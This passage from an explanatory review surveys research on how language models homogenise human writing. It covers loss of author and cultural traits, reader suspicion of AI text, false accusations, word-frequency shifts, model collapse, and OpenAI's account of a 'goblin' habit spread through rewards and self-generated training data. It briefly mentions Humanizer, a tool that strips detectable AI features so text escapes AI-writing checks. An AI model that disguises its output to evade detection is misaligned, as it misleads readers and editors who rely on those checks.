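To isolate the effect of a model, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They asked each model to rephrase the texts and, separately, to give them the best syntax and grammar. The variance of complexity fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and collection. Llama's rephrasing halved it in the Reddit stories, and GPT-3.5's rephrasing cut it by 22 per cent in the abstracts. Llama's grammar revision of the abstracts raised it by 23 per cent, though this could be chance. The paper gives the range of significant falls as 21 to 50 per cent, but one in its table is closer to 18.

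GPT-3.5 also made the texts less varied under each of ten other instructions, including requests for plain language and for a formal style. But each time, every text got the same instruction. Real writers ask for different things, and their texts would stay more varied if some asked for plain prose and others for formal prose.

In the second study, Sourati and colleagues examined what the lost variety had revealed about the writers. They used speeches from the US Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and other texts by people whose age, gender, politics, personality, empathy or moral values were known. They trained classifiers to predict each trait from the original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of the classifiers' advantage over random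 guessing that was lost on the rewritten texts.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

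When given rewritten text, the classifiers also more often mistook authors for older people, men and Democrats, and rated them as less empathic.

Because the classifiers had learned only from original texts, some of the loss may come from their unfamiliarity with model prose. Training new classifiers on the rewritten texts would show how much information about the writers remained. The third study partly avoids this problem by recalculating known links between words and traits in the rewritten texts. In the originals, women used more negative emotion words than men, by a quarter of a standard deviation, and rewriting reduced the gap to 0.09. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.20.

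Some of the links that the paper lists as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough that it was no longer statistically significant. Even at 0.064, it was too weak to reveal much about anyone.

### Edits that change the argument

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserved the meaning of the texts. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared the originals with the rewrites. On a scale where 1 means identical, 87 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.95. But a rewrite could score that high and still change a text's conclusion, because changing one clause can reverse an argument and leave the rest of the text much the same.

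*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by LLMs. In 2021, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to grammar corrections alone. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. When asked for minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns than the drafts, while the students' own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than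 5 per cent.

The models changed the essays even more without the expert feedback, so the feedback can't be the main reason they changed the content. It might still have led to some of those changes, because it covered claims and evidence as well as wording.

Plots of the embeddings show that the models moved the essays in roughly the same direction, towards a region where no student's essay had been. In terms of the four writers, this is a change in the average. The essays would count as homogenised only if they also ended up closer together, and the plots are weaker evidence for that.

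The same paper describes an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, while the other 45 wrote alone as a control group. Of the 55, 28 used the model lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The rest had the model write much of the text. These heavy users were 68.9 per cent more likely than the control group to produce an essay that took no side, a relative increase equivalent to a rise from 20 to about 34 per cent. Their essays also formed a tight cluster in the embedding plot, which suggests homogenisation.

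Heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, however, and people with no strong opinion about money may be the most likely to let a chatbot write for them. Only comparing all 55 with the 45 would take full advantage of random assignment, and that comparison would probably show a smaller effect. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with the result as people who had written alone. Dissatisfaction may therefore do little to make people rely on the model less.

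### Writing with suggestions

An early experiment linked the loss of variety to post-training. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, to produce 300 short essays on ten topics. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from the preference-trained InstructGPT. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it assisted.

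Padmakumar and He scored how much each essay's main points overlapped with those of other essays on the same topic. The average was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than those in the other two groups, whereas GPT-3 had no detectable effect. The difference is small, but it fits the evidence that post-training narrows what a model writes. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the example answers InstructGPT was also trained on.

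In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether AI suggestions also reduce differences between cultures. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half the participants saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food task and always Christmas for the festival task.

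The average similarity between Indian and American essays, again measured with embeddings, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who had none. Suggestions moved Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to those of unaided Americans, and Americans' essays 0.12 closer to those of unaided Indians.

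The Indian participants also accepted more suggestions, which made up 53 per cent of their text, compared with 42 per cent of the Americans' text. This heavier use may explain part of the difference in how much the two groups' writing shifted. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when the essays came from only 118 people.

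An Indian essay could look more American just because the writer chose sushi over biryani, so the emails, which required no cultural references, are a better test of style. A classifier correctly told Indian emails from American ones 83 per cent of the time when people wrote unaided and 60 per cent of the time when they had AI suggestions. The number of emails was small, but the result suggests that style changed as well as content. Better grammar doesn't explain it, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. Essays can also lose cultural detail. When writing about Diwali, unaided writers mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their families, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and happy gatherings.

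### Dialects and first languages

English also varies with a writer's first language, and researchers can use this variation to look for homogenisation in published work. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to predict authors' first language from the abstracts of computational linguistics papers. The study covered eight groups, with British and American English counted separately, and used 50 papers per group from each of three periods. The better classifier's accuracy fell from 72.8 per cent for papers up to 2015 to 63.3 per cent for papers from 2023 to 2025.

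Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Accuracy fell significantly between the first period and the second, 2016 to 2022, when neural machine translation became widely available. The further fall after 2022 was too small to distinguish from chance, but with only 400 papers in each period, a drop of a few percentage points could easily have gone undetected. When Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell more than it had over the years, which suggests what could happen if every author used a model this way.

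The change varied between groups. Traces of Japanese and Korean faded, but traces of French and Chinese did not follow the general decline. British English became much harder to recognise, and the classifiers mostly misclassified it as American. Not all authors were moving towards native English. European authors used fewer articles ("a" and "the") in the latest period, which brought them closer to the level once typical of East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano suspect that authors are moving towards a neutral register that models tend to produce.

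*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that scientific papers from outside the United States moved closer to American scientific prose when written with AI than comparable papers written without it. The extra similarity was consistent but very small, at 0.15 per cent in 2023 and 0.4 per cent in 2024, on a measure where papers already scored above 0.8.

Models handle some dialects badly even when asked to use them. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes an attempt to have ChatGPT rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, which produced a caricature that borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) found that models given ordinary instructions to rewrite World English texts removed about a tenth of the cultural markers. Explicitly telling the models to keep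 the markers reduced the loss by 29 per cent. The models were more likely to remove markers of politeness and tact than distinctive vocabulary.

There is much less evidence about how much writing styles vary within other languages. Lee's Korean counts, like the news counts in 34 languages, measure averages rather than variation. Translation research gives a reason for concern, because many languages have grammatical forms that English lacks. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which translation systems usually rendered "president" in French as the masculine *président*. When systems were trained repeatedly on translated text, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared from their output, but nobody has shown that French speakers are dropping the word.

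### When similarity helps

Some loss of variety is welcome. Readers of scientific papers gain little from working out an unusual sentence structure, and an author who writes in a second language may be judged unfairly because of one. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) describes models as a cheap way for such authors to overcome language barriers. In their earlier, mostly critical review, Sourati and colleagues grant that models can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone. Vanmassenhove notes that printing had already standardised spelling and grammar, though it favoured dominant dialects. Losing clues to personal traits may also have a benefit, because an employer could use them to discriminate as easily as a doctor could use them to spot depression.

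How much this similarity matters depends on the kind of writing. Methods sections can sound alike without much harm, but a college application essay is supposed to distinguish the applicant from others.

Whether writing has become less varied can depend on how variety is measured. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions raised the share of different words in the Indian participants' essays to the American level, even as the essays became more alike. If a model adds "aromatic" and "joyous" to a hundred essays, each essay has a wider vocabulary, but the essays have more in common. Padmakumar and He avoided this problem by pooling all the essays in a group and counting repetitions across them. Single words were almost as varied with InstructGPT (11.5 per cent unique) as without it (11.9 per cent). The difference was clearer in longer phrases and in the points the essays made.

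### Unaided writing

The experiments on rewriting, suggestions and heavy chatbot use all measure text that contains a model's words, so they can't show that people write more alike when they work without a model. The studies of published papers and online texts can't show this either, because they mix assisted and unaided writing.

Padmakumar and He's software recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the text InstructGPT supplied from the text people typed themselves. The similarity came from InstructGPT's text, and the parts people typed were as varied as before. This is evidence against an immediate effect on the writer, but each essay took only about 15 minutes, so the study couldn't test the effect of months of exposure.

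Keeping only the recent texts that a detector classes as human would not solve the problem, because detectors may also flag unaided writing that has moved towards AI style. A better test would randomly assign people to write with or without a model for several months, then have everyone write without one and compare how much the writing varies within each group.

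## How people judge AI-sounding language, and how writers respond

People often think less of a message when they suspect that a program wrote it. Researchers studied this early on with suggested replies, the short ready-made answers that email and chat apps offered years before ChatGPT. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue in a chat app. The app randomly gave each person either Google's suggested replies or none, and did not show which incoming messages were suggestions. People with suggestions sent about 10 per cent more messages per minute.

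Afterwards, participants rated their partner and guessed how often the partner had used suggestions. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). But the more use a participant suspected, the less cooperative and warm they found the partner. Actual use improved these ratings, an effect Hohenstein and colleagues could estimate because the app had provided suggestions at random. Suspicion was not random, so it may have lowered the ratings, or participants who found a partner cold may have decided that a machine was answering.

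People whose partners used more suggestions wrote more positively, even in messages they typed without help. This could be a small example of AI's tone spreading to unaided writing, but a second experiment with 291 pairs gave little support for that. Chats with Google's suggestions were not detectably more positive than chats without any. When the researchers excluded the suggested messages, tone hardly differed between the groups, even though one group had received deliberately negative suggestions.

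### How people try to spot AI text

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested whether people could recognise text written by the models that preceded ChatGPT. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those on dating, job and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Neither payment for accuracy nor feedback after each answer helped.

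The participants were not guessing blindly. They shared a set of cues, and most of the cues were wrong.

| Feature of the text | Participants took it as a sign of | More common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI text |
| Grammatical errors | AI | human text |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | human text |
| First person, family topics | a human | neither |

Jakesch and colleagues then used these cues to select AI texts that would seem human. Readers judged 65.7 per cent of the selected texts to be human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the texts people had written.

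Many readers have since had years of practice. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites later research in which people who used models daily for writing recognised AI non-fiction with high accuracy. But more people seem to believe they can recognise AI writing than actually can. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont, and over 90 per cent felt they could tell at least sometimes. The students named contradictory signs of AI. Some listed flowery words and long sentences, while others listed plain words and short sentences. Some looked for mistakes and others for a lack of them, and one remarked that people get suspicious when writing is too good.

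Morgenstern and colleagues compared these answers with the reasons that Wikipedia editors gave for marking pages as AI-generated. Editors did so 11,882 times between October 2024 and September 2026, and gave a reason about half the time. The students thought AI writing was neutral and unemotional, while the editors complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that each group suspects text that breaks its own rules, because students expect a friend to have feelings and opinions and editors expect an encyclopaedia to have none. Both groups often used the words "too" and "overly", which fits this explanation. Models may well also write differently in the two settings. The researchers did not check which texts really came from a model, so they can't say how often either group was right.

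The editors' reasons also became shorter. In December 2025 about 80 per cent of them mentioned a feature of the text, and by September 2026 fewer than 20 per cent did. Most now just linked to another page, at first Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing and later a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up. Three very active editors, who placed about 70 per cent of the tags, led this change, and other editors followed about two months later. The accused writer can learn from a noticeboard link that others have noticed the page, but not what was wrong with it.

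### What suspicion and disclosure cost

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, asked Americans to judge fictional freelance marketers by their press releases. People had written all the releases, but the researchers made half of them wordier by hand, changing "meet friendly villagers" to "encounter affable villagers", for example. Participants who felt sure that a person had written a release put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 for those who felt sure it came from AI.

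This gap doesn't measure the effect of suspicion alone. Participants who disliked a release may have blamed AI for its faults. They were also probably more suspicious than ordinary clients, because the researchers had told them that the freelancers might have used AI. Even so, freelancers who didn't use AI lose work when clients suspect that they did.

Readers also raise the suspicion of AI authorship unprompted. Dibia used a language model to score the complaints in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In about 4 per cent of the reviews, the reviewer suspected AI authorship. The share was 35 per cent for books about generative AI, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Some of the students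 in Vermont recognised a similar use when asked why someone in a sample conversation had replied "this feels very chatgpt". They thought the speaker simply wanted to dismiss an unwelcome opinion.

People also think less of writers who admit to using AI. Dibia summarises 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure lowered trust whether or not participants had already suspected AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many readers described extensive AI use as laziness, and 77 of the 103 comments on this theme were about texts with a disclosed AI share of at least half. A review, *Human 2.0?*, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to a sender who has handed over the effort, especially when the message is emotional.

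These penalties give writers a reason to hide their use of a model, and deleting its best-known words is an easy way to hide it. But the penalties may be weaker when raters compare chatbot answers for training, because raters know that a machine wrote both answers and have no person to fault for laziness.

### False accusations

The em dash was one of the few signs of AI writing on which the Vermont students largely agreed. Freeburg found in published essays that people differ greatly in how often they use it, so it is weak evidence against any single writer. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, searched the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers on the medical preprint server medRxiv. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.2 per cent contained an em dash, compared with 20.3 per cent in 2025. If unaided authors kept their old habits, about a fifth of the 2025 papers with an em dash would have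 had one anyway, so an accusation based on the dash alone might be wrong about that often.

The proportion is higher in genres where the mark was already more common. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted dashes set directly between words in press releases from members of the US Congress. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13 per cent in 2021 to 2023 to 24.8 per cent in 2025. By the same reasoning, a reader who took the dash as proof of AI in 2025 would have been wrong about half the time.

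Several kinds of evidence suggest that second-language writers face a greater risk of being falsely accused of using AI. One is a test of 14 detection tools by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, cited by Morgenstern and colleagues. Overall accuracy was 96 per cent on human-written text, but 76 per cent on human-written text that had been machine-translated into English. Translated text is a difficult case, since a program did choose the English words. But the ideas and arguments were the author's, and it would be false to say that a chatbot wrote the paper.

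Human readers may also suspect AI based on who the writer appears to be. In one experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, participants attributed 42.0 per cent of press releases to AI when the freelancer had an East Asian name and photograph, compared with 35.1 per cent when the freelancer appeared to be a white American. The difference was statistically significant in a simple test but not in a fuller model that included writing style. Style can't have caused the gap, because every participant saw both styles from both groups, but the result is too fragile to rely on. In the other experiments, participants suspected men more often than women, and there was no clear difference between Black and white freelancers. Once participants suspected AI, they rated every group lower by similar amounts.

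*LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, warns that features readers associate with AI can also come from an author's first language or discipline. The Nigerian objections to Paul Graham's remark about "delve" were an early example. None of these studies broke down real accusations of AI use by the writer's language background, so the size of the extra risk is unknown. Second-language writers may seem foreign if they write without help, but editing their prose may make readers suspect them of cheating.

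### Polish, courtesy and curtness

When readers don't suspect AI, its polish helps the writer. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then used each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph to write another version, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones the model had written.

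Readers thought the writers of the AI versions were clearer, better informed, friendlier, more optimistic and less angry. The odds that readers thought a writer was a native English speaker were about four times as high. The gains were largest for those whose own writing had made the weakest impression, so the writers also seemed more alike. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18 points on a 100-point scale of apparent confidence, while those who had seemed confident gained fewer than three.

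If enough people send text like this, readers may come to expect it, and an ordinary unaided email could start to look careless or cold. This is plausible, but Röttger and colleagues measured how readers judged each paragraph, not whether their standards had risen. A direct test would have people read either polished or ordinary emails for some weeks, then rate the same unaided emails. Standards could also move the other way. Several students in Vermont gave "overly nice" or "weirdly friendly" writing as a sign of AI, so a writer who wants to seem human may now have a reason to be less polite.

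Another worry is that people who spend their days giving orders to chatbots will become curt with one another. They can leave out greetings and thanks without offending a chatbot, and might then do the same with colleagues out of habit. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people kept using a chatbot's words after a short break, which shows that some habits of speech can outlast a chat, but the experiment covered synonyms, not manners. Users who copied chatbots' polite tone would instead become more courteous. To find out whether chatbot use changes manners, researchers would need to compare how people write to colleagues after weeks of using a chatbot that requires politeness and one that accepts bare commands.

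### The words that fell back

The clearest sign that writers respond to an AI style is the decline of its best-known words. Geng and Trotta tracked word frequencies in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers submitted between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, two widely read studies named words such as "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "meticulous" as signs of ChatGPT. The average frequency of the words they named began to fall in April, and "delve" fell too. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

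A rise and fall like this is unusual for style words, which have nothing to do with a paper's topic. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) identifies the 100 words whose use in arXiv papers changed most in each of nine three-year periods. Many more style words rose and then fell in 2022 to 2025 than in any earlier period, while the number of topic words that did so changed much less.

The longest record comes from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026, tracking 17 words that earlier research had linked to AI. Use of 11 of these words more than doubled between 2021–2022 and 2024, but by 2026 only six were still above double their earlier level. The table shows how differently the use of two of the words changed.

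| Uses per 10,000 words | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

"Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" followed the same path as "delve", while "emphasize", "nuance" and "enhance" stayed high, like "underscore".

### Did authors avoid the words, or did models drop them?

Geng and Trotta think authors avoided the words. Leiter and colleagues had attributed the drop in their use to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta object that a new model would have had a later effect. They also point out that their paper naming "significant" received far less attention than the two that named "intricate", so fewer authors would have known to avoid that word. Authors could also avoid a word and still use the model. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using four of the notorious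 words, it used them much less but did not drop them entirely.

The timing argument is suggestive, but it relies on a gap of only a few weeks in monthly data and on GPT-4o being the only change in the models. Thelwall and Kousha mention two other possibilities, that authors switched to different models or that companies adjusted existing ones.

Kosch and colleagues think newer models are the more likely cause of the decline in some AI-typical words. They argue that if authors were avoiding such words, all of them would have declined, and many did not. This argument is weak because authors can avoid only the words they have heard about, and "delve" is much more notorious than "nuance". Changes in the models' own word use are better evidence. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-4o already used "delve"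 much less than earlier models, so an author who accepted all its edits would have used the word less after switching to it.

"Furthermore" is more useful than "delve" for testing whether a word declined because writers were embarrassed to use it or because the models changed. It is a common connective and less known as an AI word, so embarrassment should affect it less. Most of the models tested in *Beyond Via* strongly favoured it, but GPT-5 nano did not. In arXiv abstracts, its use rose sharply and then returned almost to its earlier trend. A change of model explains this more easily than embarrassment does.

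Evidence on the em dash supports the same conclusion. By 2025 the mark was notorious, yet many models still used it heavily, so it should have become rarer if writers were avoiding it and more common if they kept using models. The share of medRxiv Discussion sections with an em dash stayed near its old level through 2023, roughly doubled in 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 it was barely higher, at 21 per cent, so the rise may have stopped, but that would be too late to suggest that the mark's reputation had much effect in 2025. Czuma found no such rise in acknowledgements and data statements, which authors have little reason to polish with a model.

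The density of em dashes in the congressional press releases stayed nearly level until 2024 and then about doubled in 2025, including in the 224 offices that published every year. Czuma treats this result as exploratory because the study failed a check set in advance. The software missed too many of the dashes it was supposed to remove, which follow the place name at the top of a release. Later checks suggest that these leftover dashes don't explain the rise, but new staff after the 2024 election might explain part of it. In CHI papers, dashes of all kinds rose by about 70 per cent in 2026 to their highest level in 44 years, although this is only one year of data.

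Use of "delve" may have started to fall in the spring of 2024 because writers avoided the word, but most of the later decline probably came from newer models using it less. Readers' dislike of the word may have contributed to both, since OpenAI said it had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes because of users' preferences. If complaints about "delve" led to a similar adjustment, readers corrected the style through OpenAI rather than through authors.

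Several kinds of evidence would separate the two explanations:

- Records of what a model suggested and what the author kept would show avoidance directly. Padmakumar and He's software collected such records for short essays, and the same could be done for papers if authors agreed.
- Researchers could have each generation of models edit the same old abstracts, and use the results to predict how common a word should be in new ones. A shortfall would be a sign of avoidance, provided they knew which models authors were using.
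- Authors who study language models are more likely to know the words' reputation. Kosch and colleagues already separate CHI papers that mention language models from those that don't, and "delve" was about equally common in both groups in 2024. A faster fall in the first group would suggest avoidance.

"Delve" also fell back in podcasts, which is another clue because the words there seldom come from a model. But speakers might have used it less simply because they came across it less often.

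### The limits of avoidance

Writers can correct only what they or their readers notice. The prose in CHI papers kept changing after "delve" had disappeared. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, the average word grew from 5.36 to 5.63 letters, a larger change than between any earlier pair of three-year periods. Flesch scores, where lower means harder to read, fell from 29.4 to 22.3. Authors also used "of", "a" and "is" less, as they packed phrases into strings of nouns, such as "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface".

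Given one paper from before 2024 and one from after, a program that looked only at these small words, such as "of" and "across", would pick out the later one 86 per cent of the time. The figure was 58 per cent for a similar comparison around 2014, and guessing would give 50. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" were declining in arXiv abstracts too, though readers are unlikely to accuse a writer of using AI on that basis.

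AI only partly explains the change at CHI. Words in its papers began to get longer in about 2021, before ChatGPT, and in the same year the conference replaced its page limit with a word limit. The conference has also grown quickly and attracted new authors. Kosch and colleagues conclude that models sped up an existing trend. They also argue that the writing did not become homogenised, mainly because each paper now uses a wider range of words. That doesn't show that the papers differ more from one another, and phrases shared between papers became slightly more common from 2021 to 2025 before falling back in 2026.

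Tools that disguise AI text miss the same features as the people who look for it. Humanizer, an add-on for AI agents with more than 63,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, removes the features on Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing, but leaves any that the list's editors have not yet noticed.

Noticing a habit also doesn't guarantee that writers will give it up, as the em dash shows. People who write without AI have to work to avoid suspicion too. Morgenstern and colleagues admit that while writing their paper they became "hyper-aware" of every em dash, every list of three and every use of "highlight" as a verb. Such caution may remove a few conspicuous habits from both human and AI writing, while longer words and denser phrases draw no comment.

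## How AI-shaped text and judgments return to training

In the fourth link of the loop, AI-shaped text and judgments could return to training at any of three points. Developers collect web pages for pretraining, reuse their models' own answers in post-training, and have people or other models compare answers. Companies publish little about their training data, so most of the evidence comes from small experiments. OpenAI investigated the best-documented case after its models began to talk about goblins.

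### Web text and model collapse

A tenth of the web pages that Pew Research Center sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing, so developers who collect web text now also collect the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training several generations of models on such output, which they call model collapse. Models lose the rare parts of the original text in the early stage, and by the late stage their output has little variety and little resemblance to that text.

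Chance alone can remove rare words. Suppose a word makes up one in every million words of human text, and a model has learned that rate exactly. If the model writes a million words, there is a 37 per cent chance that the word won't occur. A new model trained only on that output would then never see the word and could not pass it on. Words would therefore be lost over time even if models copied perfectly, which real models don't.

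Shumailov and colleagues ran the experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a collection of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that collection, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, where a lower score means better prediction. Training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, but performance declined only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original articles in each generation. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued with text about something that existed in more than 100 languages.

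Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the old web doesn't vanish when new pages appear. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When the stories each new model generated replaced the previous training set, the models got worse at predicting real test stories in every generation, but when those stories were added to the set, the models stayed as good or improved.

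Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a similar result for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is about

replacing: E × n

accumulating: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if each new batch of data replaces the old data, and 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however many generations follow, because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing collection and adds less error than the one before.

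Accumulation limits the damage but does not prevent it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model is still worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with images of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but the models stopped producing details such as glasses. A language model might lose rare phrases in the same way while its average performance remained stable.

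Researchers also disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small synthetic share can cause it. Part of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as avoided if the error stays below some ceiling, even if a model trained on clean data would do better.

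### Why new human text may not be independent

In the accumulation experiment, the original stories stay in the collection unchanged, and no new human text is added. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a related remedy, in which developers add fresh real data in every generation. Both work because the real data pull each new model back towards the original. An archive from before ChatGPT can always do this because no chatbot influenced it, but fresh human text can do it only if people still write as they would have without models.

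If people have picked up a model's habits, their new text contains some of the same error that it is supposed to correct. Collecting more of it doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but leaves a shared bias in place. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that real data come from the same source in every generation. (TinyStories, the "real" data in the language experiment, was itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment tested how well small models preserve the writing of larger ones.)

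At present, text that people paste from a model probably affects training data much more than changes in how they write unaided. In Juzek and Ward's comparison, Llama used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words before post-training and 124.9 times after it. If the post-trained version wrote a tenth of a new text collection and the rest used the word at the earlier rate, it would occur about 16 times per million, nearly four times as often as before. If the collection instead contained no model text, but people had raised their own use by 11 per cent, the average rise for AI-typical words in podcasts, the word would occur 4.8 times per million.

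That calculation concerns what a developer might collect, but developers filter and reweight web pages before training on them. It is well documented that the web contains AI text and that small models degrade when trained repeatedly on model output, but it is still an inference that AI text on the web has affected the style of today's commercial models.

### OpenAI's goblins

Developers also deliberately train models on model output, and a habit can spread that way without reaching the web. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one case. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and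 use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures.

ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

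The instructions explained some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training and used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. OpenAI does not report how much higher, but the mathematics of preference training shows that even a small advantage can produce a strong habit.

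OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit that training strengthens in one setting can appear in another.

OpenAI then describes how the habit fed on itself:

1. The reward favoured a playful style.
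2. Some of the answers it favoured contained creature words.
3. The model began to use those words more often in its training answers.
4. OpenAI used answers written by the model as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on those examples made the model still more likely to use the words.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

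In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although that model never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention them unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

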